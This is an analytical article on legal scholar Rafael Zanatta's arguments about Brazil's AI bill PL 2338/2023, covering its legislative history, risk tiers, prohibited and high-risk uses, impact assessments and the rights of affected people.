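# Rafael Zanatta on risk and rights in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

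## Why Zanatta opposed an AI law made only of principles

Rafael Zanatta is a Brazilian legal scholar and co-director of Data Privacy Brasil, a non-profit that works on data protection and digital rights. He has written, mostly with co-authors, on PL 2338/2023, a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would set general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. That day, Paula Guedes spoke to the press for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a collective that counted 51 civil-society and academic organisations in 2022. She described the approved text as a guaranteed minimum and expected new amendments in the Chamber (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024).

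Under article 65 of the Constitution, a bill that passes one house of Congress goes to the other for review. If the second house approves it, the president signs or vetoes it. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the house where it began. During this process a rapporteur, the member who reports on the bill, may replace the whole text with a new one, called a substitute.

Brazil already had a general law on personal data when Congress began considering AI legislation. The LGPD (Law 13,709 of 2018) lets people object to abusive processing of their data, ask for an explanation of automated decisions and move their data to another provider. A national authority, the ANPD, has overseen the law since 2020. The LGPD applies to AI systems only when they process personal data.

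Zanatta came to AI from this field. Tech Policy Press' *Rafael Zanatta* lists a law degree from Maringá, master's degrees from São Paulo and Turin, and a doctorate from the University of São Paulo. Zanatta's *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil* (2023), which grew out of the doctorate, argues that individual control over data has failed because companies sort people into groups by patterns that no single person can see. It defends collective rights, which prosecutors, public defenders and NGOs can claim in court. Zanatta had worked on such a case at Idec, a consumer organisation that sued to stop a company from reading passengers' emotions on a São Paulo metro line.

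Zanatta's interest in risk also predates the AI bills. *Autodeterminação informacional vs. Regulação do risco* (Prazeres, 2022) describes a 2017 conference paper in which he compared two models of data protection. One gives individuals rights and relies on their consent. In the other, risk regulation, the state gathers information about risks, sets standards of conduct, enforces them and monitors whether behaviour changes, as it does for medicines, processed food and pollution. Zanatta saw a danger that, under risk regulation, companies, the regulator and a few specialised NGOs might do all the bargaining and leave out ordinary citizens. In slides for the Chamber of Deputies in May 2018, he nevertheless asked for both stronger rights and duties on companies, with closer impact assessment where the risk was high (Zanatta, 2018).

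### Bill 21/2020

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck presented Bill 21/2020, the first of the two AI bills, in February 2020. His version had 16 articles and drew on the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, according to Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2024). Bismarck wanted the state to use AI in public services and to train workers for a market with fewer jobs. Little happened until March 2021, when the Chamber's science and technology committee made Luísa Canziani its rapporteur. In May another deputy asked for the urgency procedure, which brings a bill to the floor faster.

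Canziani's substitute of September 2021 still drew on the OECD but changed the aim to legal certainty and investment. In her report, she explained that, unlike the European proposal of the time, her text contained no outright bans and no advance definition of high-risk AI. She left both to "legislation, regulation or subsequent sectoral self-regulation". The Chamber passed the substitute on 29 September by 413 votes to 15.

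The Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), the text that went to the Senate, has ten articles. Its non-discrimination principle calls for "mitigation of the possibility" of discriminatory use. Under "search for neutrality", it recommends that AI developers and operators identify and reduce unlawful bias. The state may make specific rules only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law, and sectoral bodies may recognise self-regulatory institutions. Liability generally depends on fault, although consumers keep the stricter protection of the Consumer Code. No article sets a penalty, a gap that FGV (2022), a Brazilian university and research institute, also noted.

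Figueira and colleagues attribute this outcome largely to lobbying, and cite a journalist's report on Frente Digital, a group that gathered support for the bill from Google, Facebook and others. Lobbying may explain the text, but it accounts less well for the size of the majority. The left-wing Workers' Party first tried to delay the vote and then withdrew its obstruction, according to the official summary of the session, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021). Only 15 deputies voted against the bill, so few can have seen a law of principles as a serious threat.

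Critics have also overstated how closed the process was, though their complaint about speed is fairer. Canziani requested public hearings in May 2021 and invited universities and industry groups. One speaker, Vainzof, recommended a risk-based approach in slides that survive, *Princípios, direitos e deveres para o uso de IA (PL 21/2020)* (2021). Yet an article by Marina Garrote, one of Zanatta's two co-authors, in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2023), describes the bill as passing without public hearings.

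### The case against principles alone

In a 2024 article in *Technology and Regulation*, Figueira and colleagues criticise Canziani's text, although the Senate had by then moved on to PL 2338/2023. They first argue that its principles are weak. A provision that AI should benefit humanity gives nobody a duty and leaves open whose idea of humanity counts. A company can endorse it and change nothing, which they call "ethics washing". The non-discrimination principle has the same defect because it calls for mitigation but does not prohibit discriminatory systems. Data Privacy Brasil had already argued in its *Nota Técnica* (2021), issued in the month of the vote, that ethics was insufficient, partly because it treats harms as individual when they are systemic.

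This criticism is nearly right about the bill's wording. The bill does turn one principle, transparency, into a right to know when one is talking to a chatbot, who is responsible for a system and, where fundamental rights are at stake, the general criteria by which the system works. But it doesn't name a body to hear complaints or set any consequence for a company that fails to disclose this information.

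The authors argue that someone has to choose the standard by which a system counts as neutral, and that in an unequal society this choice favours some people over others. They take an example from Silvio Almeida, a jurist who spoke at a Senate hearing in May 2022 and later became human rights minister. If software that selects students for public universities rewards the material that white private schools teach, it will disadvantage black pupils from public schools, even if race is not among its inputs. Correcting errors in the data would not help, because the inequality lies in the standard.

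Figueira and colleagues connect this with Lélia Gonzalez, a black feminist thinker who described Brazilian racism as racism by denial. The belief that Brazil is a "racial democracy", in which black, white and indigenous people live in harmony, allows lawmakers to treat race as irrelevant. They also draw on the legal scholar Adilson Moreira, who argues that equality under the Constitution means protecting subordinated groups and that treating everyone identically is not enough. By this reasoning, a bill that recommends neutrality but leaves out police violence and wrongful arrests through facial recognition is not itself neutral, and they call it an example of "White Lawmaking".

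They propose obligations that apply before harm occurs (*ex ante* obligations). They criticize the bill because it does not require an assessment of effects on human rights, ban facial recognition in public security or predictive systems in criminal justice, or give a role to the communities that bear the consequences. They also want the law to treat effects on vulnerable groups as a sign of high risk, and to require steps that promote equity because they consider it insufficient merely to abstain from discrimination.

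This last step is the weakest. The history of racism described in the paper gives good reason to distrust a neutral-sounding law, but it does not show that impact assessments reduce discrimination, and the paper offers no evidence from a place that has tried them. The paper also overstates its case in saying that the bill has no legal instruments for analysing risk, because article 6 of the bill contains a guideline on "risk-based management". The content of that guideline still supports the paper's wider point. Under the guideline, the state should keep its intervention proportional to a system's risks and weigh those risks against social and financial benefits. The government may ask for information on security measures in high-risk cases, but no company has to assess anything before it puts a system to use.

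One argument for light rules was that principles last longer than a statute about a single technology. Figueira and colleagues quote Carlos Affonso Souza, Fabro Steibel and Ronaldo Lemos on the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 Brazilian internet law that inspired the first AI bill. In their account, such a statute becomes outdated as soon as the technology changes, and then either has little application or restricts innovation. Canziani added that ignorance about a new technology leads to excessive regulation, which discourages adoption, and that a restrained framework would attract new investors. In a manifesto with other groups, the software industry association ABES (2021) praised her text for encouraging good practice without prior bans and for moving the debate to sectoral regulators, who know the technical context.

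Existing law could also address some harms from AI, but its remedies can come too late to prevent them. Idec won its metro case under consumer legislation, and the company was fined R$500,000, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. By then, the company had already collected the passengers' biometric data.

The obsolescence argument is stronger against a fixed list of technologies than against a duty to assess risks or a list that a regulator can update. Souza and his co-authors themselves wanted regulation to preserve fundamental rights. Canziani's text gave companies little legal certainty, because they could not tell from it which uses a later rule might ban. The argument about sectoral knowledge is harder to answer, and PL 2338/2023 keeps a role for sectoral regulators.

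### The Commission of Jurists

The Senate did not vote on the Chamber's bill. In early 2022 it set up a Commission of Jurists to help draft a substitute for Bill 21/2020 and two other AI bills, according to the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final*. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a data protection scholar, was rapporteur. Bruno Bioni, who directs Data Privacy Brasil alongside Zanatta, was a member. Mendes later sat on the panel that examined Zanatta's doctorate and wrote an introduction to his book. Zanatta's praise for what the Commission produced should therefore carry less weight than an outsider's, since he was praising the work of close colleagues.

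The Commission heard Brazilian speakers in May 2022 and foreign speakers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in June. Figueira and colleagues note that the foreign experts spoke mostly of human dignity and of controlling risks in advance, while many of the Brazilians spoke of structural racism.

The Commission had no black or indigenous members, as the Coalizão Direitos na Rede pointed out, and critics also said its members came from too few regions and disciplines. Figueira and colleagues accept the criticism but add that the hearings were more diverse than the membership. The objection matters for their own argument, because if lawmakers need the experience of subordinated groups to judge what counts as a harm, inviting those groups to testify is a weaker remedy than letting them draft the law. The Commission delivered its report in December 2022, and Pacheco's bill of May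 2023 reproduced its proposal.

### Risk regulation and rights

Risk regulation makes legal duties heavier or lighter according to the risk a system poses to people's interests and rights. *Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023), a Data Privacy Brasil paper that lists Zanatta as a director and not as an author, compares it to a pyramid: many uses with few obligations at the base, high-risk uses with more obligations in the middle, and prohibited uses at the top. The law sets criteria for classifying a system, so that the list of high-risk uses can change with the technology.

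Zanatta shares this account and arrived at it independently of the paper. In an article on data protection, Zanatta (2018) already wrote of "calibration" between risks, innovations and immunities.

Risk-based regulation does not by itself protect anyone. Bioni and colleagues stress that it comes in several forms, from direct state control to self-regulation. In Canziani's text, for example, the level of risk helped to decide whether the state should intervene at all, while in PL 2338/2023 it decides how heavy a company's duties are. The newer bill also takes a rights-based approach. It gives affected people claims they can enforce themselves, besides placing duties on companies and public bodies. Some of these rights apply whatever the level of risk. Bioni and colleagues call the combination of risk and rights difficult, since a person harmed by a low-risk system still needs a right to invoke.

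When Pacheco introduced the bill, Zanatta and Bioni welcomed it in *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2023) as strong legislation centred on rights. They described its risk assessment as a "calibration oriented toward fundamental rights", with stricter control for high-risk uses. They also praised its civil liability rules, which they placed in the tradition of the 1990 Consumer Protection Code, and its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. These definitions also cover discrimination by proxy, where an apparently neutral criterion stands in for race or another protected trait. Bioni rejected the idea that regulation would stifle innovation.

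The note addresses much of what Zanatta and his co-authors objected to in Bill 21/2020, but it does not specifically criticize the new text. His colleagues Bioni, Garrote and Guedes were more reserved. They found that the bill's framework for impact assessment did not expressly include collective rights, such as the rights to work and to a healthy environment, and they wanted stronger provisions on public participation. Both gaps relate to concerns that Zanatta had raised about data protection since 2017.

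## How the Senate text sorts AI systems by risk

The CTIA, the temporary Senate committee that rewrote PL 2338/2023 in 2024, approved its text on 5 December, five days before the full Senate voted. Between the two votes, Zanatta and Mariana Rielli, who direct Data Privacy Brasil with Bioni, published *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), which explained the committee's text and urged senators to pass it. Their analysis also applies to the text the Senate approved, because the Senate accepted no floor amendments and changed only the wording of Article 44, according to the official record of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

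The bill has special rules for two tiers, excessive risk and high risk. It prohibits excessive-risk uses, some with exceptions. It allows high-risk uses, but with extra duties for companies and public bodies and extra rights for the people affected. Every other system is low risk. The bill doesn't list low-risk uses, but Brasil de Fato suggests virtual assistants, translators and customer service tools as likely examples. Systems still in research or testing fall outside the bill until someone puts them on the market or into service.

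### The preliminary assessment

Under Article 12, a company or public body "may" assess a system's risk before marketing or using it. This preliminary assessment is a simplified self-assessment used only to find the right tier. It counts as good practice and can bring benefits, such as priority when the authorities check whether a system conforms to the law. Sectoral regulators, such as the health agency or the Central Bank, can simplify or waive the assessment.

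Skipping the assessment does not exempt a company from the high-risk tier's duties, which depend on what the system does. A sectoral regulator can also demand a preliminary assessment. The ANPD, working with the sectoral regulators, can move a system to another tier after giving the company notice and a chance to defend itself. But regulators can use these powers only if they know the system exists, and companies will mostly choose to do an optional assessment when they expect a result that suits them.

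Zanatta and Rielli describe the preliminary assessment as encouragement to self-assess and do not object to its being optional. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, later did. Its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a collective text that lists Zanatta as a director and not as an author, asks deputies to replace "may" with "must", because companies need the preliminary assessment to find out whether they owe the fuller one for high-risk systems. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) makes the same request and adds that a compulsory assessment would not affect innovation at all, since the bill exempts research and testing. That claim is overstated, because a firm would still have to do the assessment before launch, but a simplified self-assessment is a small burden. In the Senate, Mecias de Jesus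 had proposed deleting the provisions on preliminary assessment through amendment 135, which the committee rejected.

### Prohibited uses

Article 13 prohibits seven kinds of AI system. It bans systems that induce people to behave in ways that damage their own or others' health, safety or rights, systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same end, and systems that enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material. It also bans using AI to predict from personality or past behaviour whether someone will commit a crime, and bars public authorities from giving people a universal score that governs their access to goods, services and public policies. The last two bans cover autonomous weapons and live biometric identification at a distance in public spaces.

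Several of these bans have limits. The ban on scoring applies only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate". The ban on autonomous weapons does not cover the armed forces' own systems if they serve only national defence, because the bill does not apply to such systems.

The most important qualifier is the phrase *com o propósito de* ("for the purpose of"), which introduces the three bans on direct harm and the ban on predicting crime. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to delete it because intent is hard to prove. It argues that, under the current wording, a tool that can generate child abuse images is lawful as long as nobody built it for that purpose. The Coalition's claim that the phrase also removes the incentive to build strong safeguards is less convincing, because the same article requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems, whatever the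 developers intended. However, the product does not become illegal if those measures fail.

### Live facial recognition

The ban on live biometric identification covers facial recognition by cameras in streets, stations and other spaces open to the public. It does not cover searches of recorded footage, which are not live. It also has four exceptions:

- criminal investigations and proceedings, if a judge has given reasoned permission in advance, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
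- searches for victims of crime and missing people, and grave and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, if the police tell a judge immediately;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and court-ordered restrictions.

Only the first exception requires a judge to approve the scanning beforehand. The fourth relies on warrants that judges have already issued, but this is a weak limit. To find one fugitive in a crowd, the system has to compare every passing face with a list. Because some warrants are always outstanding, police could cite this exception to keep the cameras running permanently. According to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), researchers from the federal public defender's office and CESeC, a centre that studies public security, concluded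 that the exceptions amount in practice to a broad authorisation.

The bill requires any use under the exceptions to be proportionate, strictly necessary and subject to control by the courts, and it requires a public official to review what the algorithm infers. Coalizão Direitos na Rede complains that the bill assigns the exceptions no risk tier and no governance rules. This is only partly right, since Zanatta and Rielli point to a separate rule that public authorities must make an impact assessment when they use biometric systems to identify people.

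Data Privacy Brasil opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024. Zanatta and Rielli mention this in a parenthesis and recommend the bill anyway, so they evidently thought the rest of the bill justified accepting the exceptions. Zanatta had argued against the technology in his paper with Figueira and Garrote. They cite a count by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network that monitors policing and collected its own data because there were no official figures. Between March and October 2019, it found 151 arrests made with facial recognition in Bahia, Ceará, Paraíba, Rio de Janeiro and Santa Catarina. Of those arrested whose race was known, 90.5% were black.

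By the paper's figure, black people make up 56.3% of Brazil's population, so the gap is large. But the count does not show how many of the arrests were mistakes or how they compare with ordinary arrests in the same five states. The paper offers two explanations for racial harm: the software is worse at telling black faces apart, and the police databases already contain mostly black people. The second problem would remain even if the software made no errors, so better accuracy would not meet Zanatta's objection, which is partly about whom the police are looking for.

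The main argument for police use of facial recognition is that it helps find fugitives, since no officer can remember the faces of thousands of wanted people. *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), an article in a public-security journal, examines how effective the technology is at catching them. Three of its authors give e-mail addresses at Rio's military police, so it offers a view from inside the force. Rio adopted the technology at Carnival in 2019, and its use has since grown across the country. In the Senate, Mecias de Jesus proposed removing the ban altogether and exempting public bodies from governance duties that might endanger public security, according to a rapporteur's report from the Senado Federal. The committee rejected both amendments.

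Arresting fugitives is a benefit, but it has to be weighed against the number of innocent people stopped. The Coalition cites press reports of such cases, including a man detained at a stadium and an elderly man in São Paulo whom a system misidentified as a wanted rapist. It wants to ban live identification for public security without exceptions, but a side effect of its proposed wording is that the ban would cover only public security. The Senate text also prohibits live identification by shops and other private operators, and none of its four exceptions is meant for them.

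Congress may also settle part of this through a separate bill on facial recognition by public bodies and operators of essential services. That bill had reached the Senate from the Chamber and was awaiting its next step on 1 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023).

### High-risk uses

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses. The table groups them and shows the main qualifiers, following the summary by Zanatta and Rielli.

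| Area | Listed uses | Main qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | Critical infrastructure such as traffic control, water and electricity; autonomous vehicles in public areas; medical diagnosis and procedures | The risk must be significant. Infrastructure software must also be decisive for the outcome. |
| Education, work and services | Student selection and assessment; hiring, promotion, dismissal and evaluation of workers; access to essential services and welfare; priority of emergency calls | Student selection software must be a determining factor. Monitoring students purely for safety does not count. |
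| Justice, policing and borders | Help for judges with facts or law; analysis of large datasets to find crime patterns; checking evidence and predicting offences; biometric emotion recognition; admission to the country | Software for judges must put freedoms or democracy at risk, and administrative tasks do not count. Biometric checks that only confirm identity do not count. |

The qualifiers keep trivial software out of the tier. A program that prints exam timetables should not need an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. But the qualifiers also leave room for dispute. If a university ranks applicants by software and an employee signs off on the ranking, the university can say that the employee decides, even if he or she never changes the order. Whether the software was a "determining" factor then depends on what happens in practice, which an outsider can rarely see. "Significant"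 risk raises a similar problem, because the company is usually the first to judge it.

The high-risk list also overlaps with the bans. Article 13 prohibits systems meant to use people's traits or past behaviour to assess their risk of committing crimes or other infractions. Article 14 classes as high-risk, and so permits, systems that administrative authorities use to predict infractions by profiling individuals. Zanatta and Rielli reproduce both provisions without commenting on the conflict. The Coalition would move this kind of prediction to the prohibited list, along with emotion recognition, for which it sees no scientific basis. The system that Idec challenged on the São Paulo metro would probably count as high-risk under the Senate text, so a company could install such a system if it met the extra duties.

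### Three systems sorted

Zanatta and Rielli give a language model that can imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour as an example of a prohibited product. They refer to a 14-year-old in the United States who died after compulsive use of a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. The ban clearly applies if a company designed such a chatbot to push users towards self-harm. However, Article 13 is based on a system's purpose, while Zanatta and Rielli focus on what the model can do, and most companies that offer character chatbots want to entertain people and keep them talking.

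They have a better argument under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. It covers exploitation with "the objective or the effect" of inducing harmful behaviour, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the company wanted the harm. The prosecutor would still have to show that the company meant to exploit a vulnerability, such as a teenager's loneliness. If that fails, the chatbot would drop two tiers, to the same one as translation and customer service tools, because nothing on the high-risk list describes it. Its developer would still have to take measures against prohibited uses.

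A tool that decides who receives welfare is easier to classify, because Article 14 lists systems that evaluate eligibility for social assistance and social security as high-risk. The system only has to evaluate eligibility, so a ministry could not avoid the high-risk tier by having an official approve each result. The tool is lawful, but someone has to assess its impact, and claimants gain rights to an explanation and to human review.

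Software that forecasts how much stock a warehouse needs is on neither list and is low-risk, so no one has to assess its impact. If the same software starts to rate how fast each worker packs boxes, it becomes high-risk, because evaluating workers' performance is on the high-risk list. The tier depends on how the system is used, so a company that adds a function may have to classify its system again.

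### The algorithmic impact assessment

The main duty in the high-risk tier is to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, an analysis of a system's effects on fundamental rights and of the measures taken against harm. Under Article 25, the developer (who builds the system) or the applicator (who uses it in their own name or for their own benefit) must do the assessment if they introduce the system or put it into circulation on the market. The extent of the duty depends on their role.

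In the welfare example, the contractor that wrote the software is the developer and the ministry is the applicator. The wording fits the contractor better, since the ministry does not obviously put anything on a market. Yet the ministry knows who the claimants are and what happens to those it turns down. Article 25 lets each party request information from the others, subject to trade secret protection, but a clearer division of the work would help.

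The assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. It must be ready before the system goes on the market and take account of the specific context. The company must then update it throughout the system's life, at least when the system changes significantly. If a serious and unexpected risk appears later, the company must tell the sectoral regulator and the other firms in the chain at once, and where necessary the people affected.

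Zanatta and Rielli call the assessment a key instrument of transparency, but they explain that the public will see only its conclusions, and only as far as trade secrets and a future regulation allow. Someone rejected by the welfare tool might therefore read that its developer found the risk acceptable without learning how the developer tested the tool.

They also note that companies can choose their own method. In September 2025, Data Privacy Brasil treated the lack of a common method as a defect and proposed at least four stages: preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. A company would have to record, among other things, how the system works, how many people it could harm, the results of tests for discrimination, and any risk remaining after mitigation.

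The main reason was that waiting for each sector's regulator to define the method would delay enforcement, since regulators use the assessment to check whether a company has met its obligations. Enforcement would also start unevenly, because companies under a quick regulator would face checks before companies under a slow one. Data Privacy Brasil adds that even a company acting in good faith could be penalized for choosing the wrong method.

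The argument is partly persuasive. Article 25 already sets minimum contents, so regulators would have a starting point, but it gives little guidance on how to produce them. It also requires both the ANPD and the sectoral regulators to set criteria, which could lead to contradictory rules. Data Privacy Brasil would let the sectoral regulators act only after the ANPD has published general rules. If the ANPD is slow, this could delay every sector, although the four stages would apply in the meantime. A second new article in the proposal describes a "simplified procedure" but fails to specify who may use it.

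### Adding uses to the high-risk list

Articles 15 and 16 let the authorities identify new high-risk uses based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Zanatta and Rielli call it crucial that the committee kept this power. They describe pressure to weaken the opening of Article 15, "possibly supported by the federal government", and warn that removing the authorities' power to intervene could leave the new oversight system unable to regulate or supervise. Brasil de Fato also reported a push to stop regulators from designating new systems as high-risk. It said the criteria in the rapporteur's earlier text included large-scale use, significant legal effects and harm to people's access to public services.

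The character chatbot shows why Zanatta's point matters. If a court reads the ban narrowly, the only remedy within the risk tiers is for a regulator to add such chatbots to the high-risk list. If the regulator could not add to the list, Congress would have to pass a new law for each use it had not foreseen.

Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis before regulators add to the high-risk tier, and the affected industries may comment. The article also lets sectoral regulators list cases within the areas Article 14 covers that are *not* high-risk, a power Zanatta and Rielli do not discuss. A regulator close to the companies it oversees could use this power to shrink the tier.

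### Industry objections

The power to add uses also creates legal uncertainty for companies. A firm may launch a product as low-risk and later find that a regulator has reclassified it, or that a word such as "significant" is read more broadly than its lawyers expected. Compliance costs money too, since a high-risk system needs an assessment before launch and updates for as long as it is in use. Business had a chance to press these points at a committee hearing on risk classification. Most of the eight invited speakers had ties to companies or business groups, according to the agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024). The rapporteur's report in the same document records a warning from the federal audit court that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation.

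FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, writes that the lack of a specific AI law also leaves companies unsure of their position, and it asks for clear rules. The bill requires notice and provides for transition periods when new uses are added to the list, which reduces the risk of surprise but cannot remove it.

Zanatta and Rielli reply to concerns about cost that risk regulation can be asymmetrical and favour small and innovative businesses. The bill gives small firms and start-ups priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision for a limited time with some rules suspended. It also lets the authorities simplify impact assessments for certain types of company. But the sandboxes help only before launch, and the authorities have yet to write the rules needed for simplified assessments.

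Lighter duties for small firms also leave the people affected with less protection, because a faulty hiring tool does the same harm to an applicant whatever the size of the firm that built it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would therefore relax only the preliminary assessment for small companies and keep the full duties for high-risk products. Otherwise, it argues, large groups could leave the development of risky systems to small firms and buy them afterwards.

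## The rights of people affected, and how they depend on risk

In the text the Senate approved, a system's risk tier determines people's rights as well as companies' duties. Article 5 gives three rights to anyone affected by AI, whatever the tier. Article 6 adds three more for people affected by high-risk systems. The bill defines an affected person as anyone on whom a system has a direct or indirect impact, whether or not they are a customer. Groups can hold these rights as well as individuals.

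### Rights that apply to every AI system

People have a right to information about their interactions with AI, including whether an interaction is automated. Companies must give this information free of charge and in an accessible form, using standard icons. Systems dedicated solely to cybersecurity and cyber defence are exempt. The LGPD and related legislation govern the right to privacy and data protection. People also have a right to be protected from unlawful or abusive discrimination and to have discriminatory bias corrected.

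Article 5 also requires systems intended for vulnerable groups, such as children and older people, to use language suited to their age and cognitive capacity and to serve their best interests. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants this to cover every system that affects such groups. The wider rule would include, for example, a general chatbot built for adults that many teenagers use.

The bill defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, based on personal characteristics, that has the purpose or effect of unlawfully or abusively restricting someone's equal enjoyment of rights. Setting hiring software to reject women would fall under this definition. Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose software favours applicants who live near the office, in a city where most black residents live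 on the outskirts. The rule doesn't mention race, but it gives black applicants lower scores.

Under the Senate text, that disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination only if the rule is itself "abusive or unlawful". The May 2023 text, published by the Senado Federal, treated such a disadvantage as discrimination unless the rule had a reasonable and legitimate justification. The older wording focused on the employer's reasons for preferring nearby applicants. The newer wording suggests that the applicant has to show the preference is abusive, but does not explain what "abusive" means.

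Zanatta and Rielli list both definitions among the things senators retained. This is correct for the last weeks of 2024, which they compared, but the definition of indirect discrimination had become weaker since 2023. Zanatta had reason to point this out, since he argues in his paper with Figueira and Garrote that apparently neutral standards can reproduce racial inequality.

### Additional rights against high-risk systems

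People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of its decisions, recommendations and predictions. They can contest any of these and request a review, but they have a right to human review only of decisions. The explanation must be free, in simple language and available within a reasonable time, which depends on the complexity of the system and the number of firms involved. The ANPD will set deadlines and can create a simpler procedure, taking into account the size of the company.

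Article 8 separately calls for human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can understand them and intervene. A company can skip this oversight if it proves that it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then adopt effective alternatives. The Coalition would instead keep systems without human oversight off the market. That is reasonable when oversight is impossible but harsh when it is only expensive, since it could block a useful diagnostic tool because of the cost of supervising it.

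Human involvement does not always protect people either. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, rejected an amendment that would have removed human-supervised court software from the high-risk list. In *Complementação de Voto*, the report he presented on 28 November 2024, he reasoned that operators may trust AI results too much and fail to question them. The same could happen in a human review if the reviewer sees the software's score first, and Article 6 does not require the reviewer to assess the case afresh.

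Zanatta and Rielli identify two limits on the rights in Article 6. Trade and industrial secrets can restrict an explanation, although the company must still provide "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information. The second limit is that companies implement all three rights "considering the state of the art" in technology. Gomes's draft defines this as the technical means that are reasonable and available, based on scientific evidence and established good practice. He explained that the rights should extend as far as is technically feasible, with effective alternatives where they are not feasible.

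The Coalition objects that a system is unfit for use if its makers cannot provide even a minimal explanation. It has a point, because the state-of-the-art limit could reward a company for choosing an opaque model over one it can explain. But the same provision always requires companies to take effective and proportional measures, so opacity does not fully excuse them. The Coalition's amendment would delete both this requirement and the limit but keep the exception for trade secrets, which companies will probably find easier to invoke than the limits of technology.

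### A rejected job applicant

For example, a woman applies for a job through a company's website. Software from an outside supplier scores her CV, and the company rejects her. Recruitment and screening tools are on the high-risk list, so she has rights under both articles. The employer is the applicator and the supplier is the developer.

She can ask why she received her score, contest it and have a person review the decision. It makes sense for her to start with the employer, because it made the decision and can change it. She may have to wait longer if the employer needs information from the supplier. Article 9 requires the firms responsible for high-risk systems to tell people how to exercise their rights. The ANPD and the sectoral regulators are to set guidelines on how people can exercise them against each firm.

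A useful explanation might show the applicant that the software marked her down for a two-year gap in employment. She could reply that she was caring for a child and ask the reviewer to disregard the gap. The supplier could probably withhold the exact weight of each factor as a trade secret. None of these rights entitles her to the job, and the reviewer may reach the same result. If the employer ignores her, Article 11 lets her complain to the authorities or go to court, alone or through a collective action. A collective case may be better for proving discrimination, since a single applicant sees only her own result.

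If the same tool were treated as low-risk, the applicant would lose the bill's rights to explanation, contestation and human review. A regulator might have listed tools of this kind as not high-risk, or the employer might treat the tool that way, claiming that it only puts CVs in order. The applicant would keep her right not to suffer discrimination but have less information to prove that she had. She might not even learn that the company used software, because Article 5 refers to "interactions" with AI, and it is unclear whether someone interacts with a program that processes her CV in the background. The May 2023 text avoided this doubt by requiring companies to disclose automated decisions as well as automated interactions.

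The LGPD would fill part of the gap. Its Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions that define their professional profile. They can also ask for the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade secret protection. If a company withholds these as trade secrets, the ANPD can audit the processing for discrimination.

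However, the LGPD does not require a human to carry out the review, and it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer can avoid the review if a recruiter approved the software's ranking. Article 6 of the AI bill does not have the "solely" condition. The ANPD has named the protection of rights as one of the points where the bill and the LGPD interact.

Another bill may also help some people. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text on the rights of AI consumers. The text includes human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination, but a job applicant may not count as a consumer.

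### How the rights changed after 2023

The May 2023 text did not tie any right to a risk tier. The table compares its Articles 5 to 12 with the Senate text.

| Right | May 2023 text | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Any system. Before use, people learn what the system does, who operates it, what types of personal data it uses and what role humans play. | Any system. People learn about their interactions with AI. |
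| Privacy and data protection | Any system | Any system |
| Non-discrimination | Any system | Any system, with a narrower definition of indirect discrimination |
| Explanation | Any system, within 15 days, with one possible extension of 15 days | High-risk systems only, within a "reasonable" time |
| Contestation and human review | Any system, if the result has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person | High-risk systems only, with no test of effects |
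| Final human decision | Any system, if the impact is hard to reverse or there may be a danger to life or physical safety | No separate right; human oversight of high-risk systems |

The older right to an explanation was also more detailed. It covered the system's logic, the data and their source, and the criteria for the decision and, where appropriate, their weighting. The article on explanations contained no exception for trade secrets.

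The biggest change is that in the Senate text, the rights to contest a decision and to have a human review it depend on the type of system, whereas in 2023 they depended on what happened to the person. Gomes wrote that he removed the "relevant legal effects" test to reinforce risk-based regulation and give companies more legal certainty. He also limited the right to human determination to high-risk systems, where he considered it covered by the rights to explanation, review and contestation.

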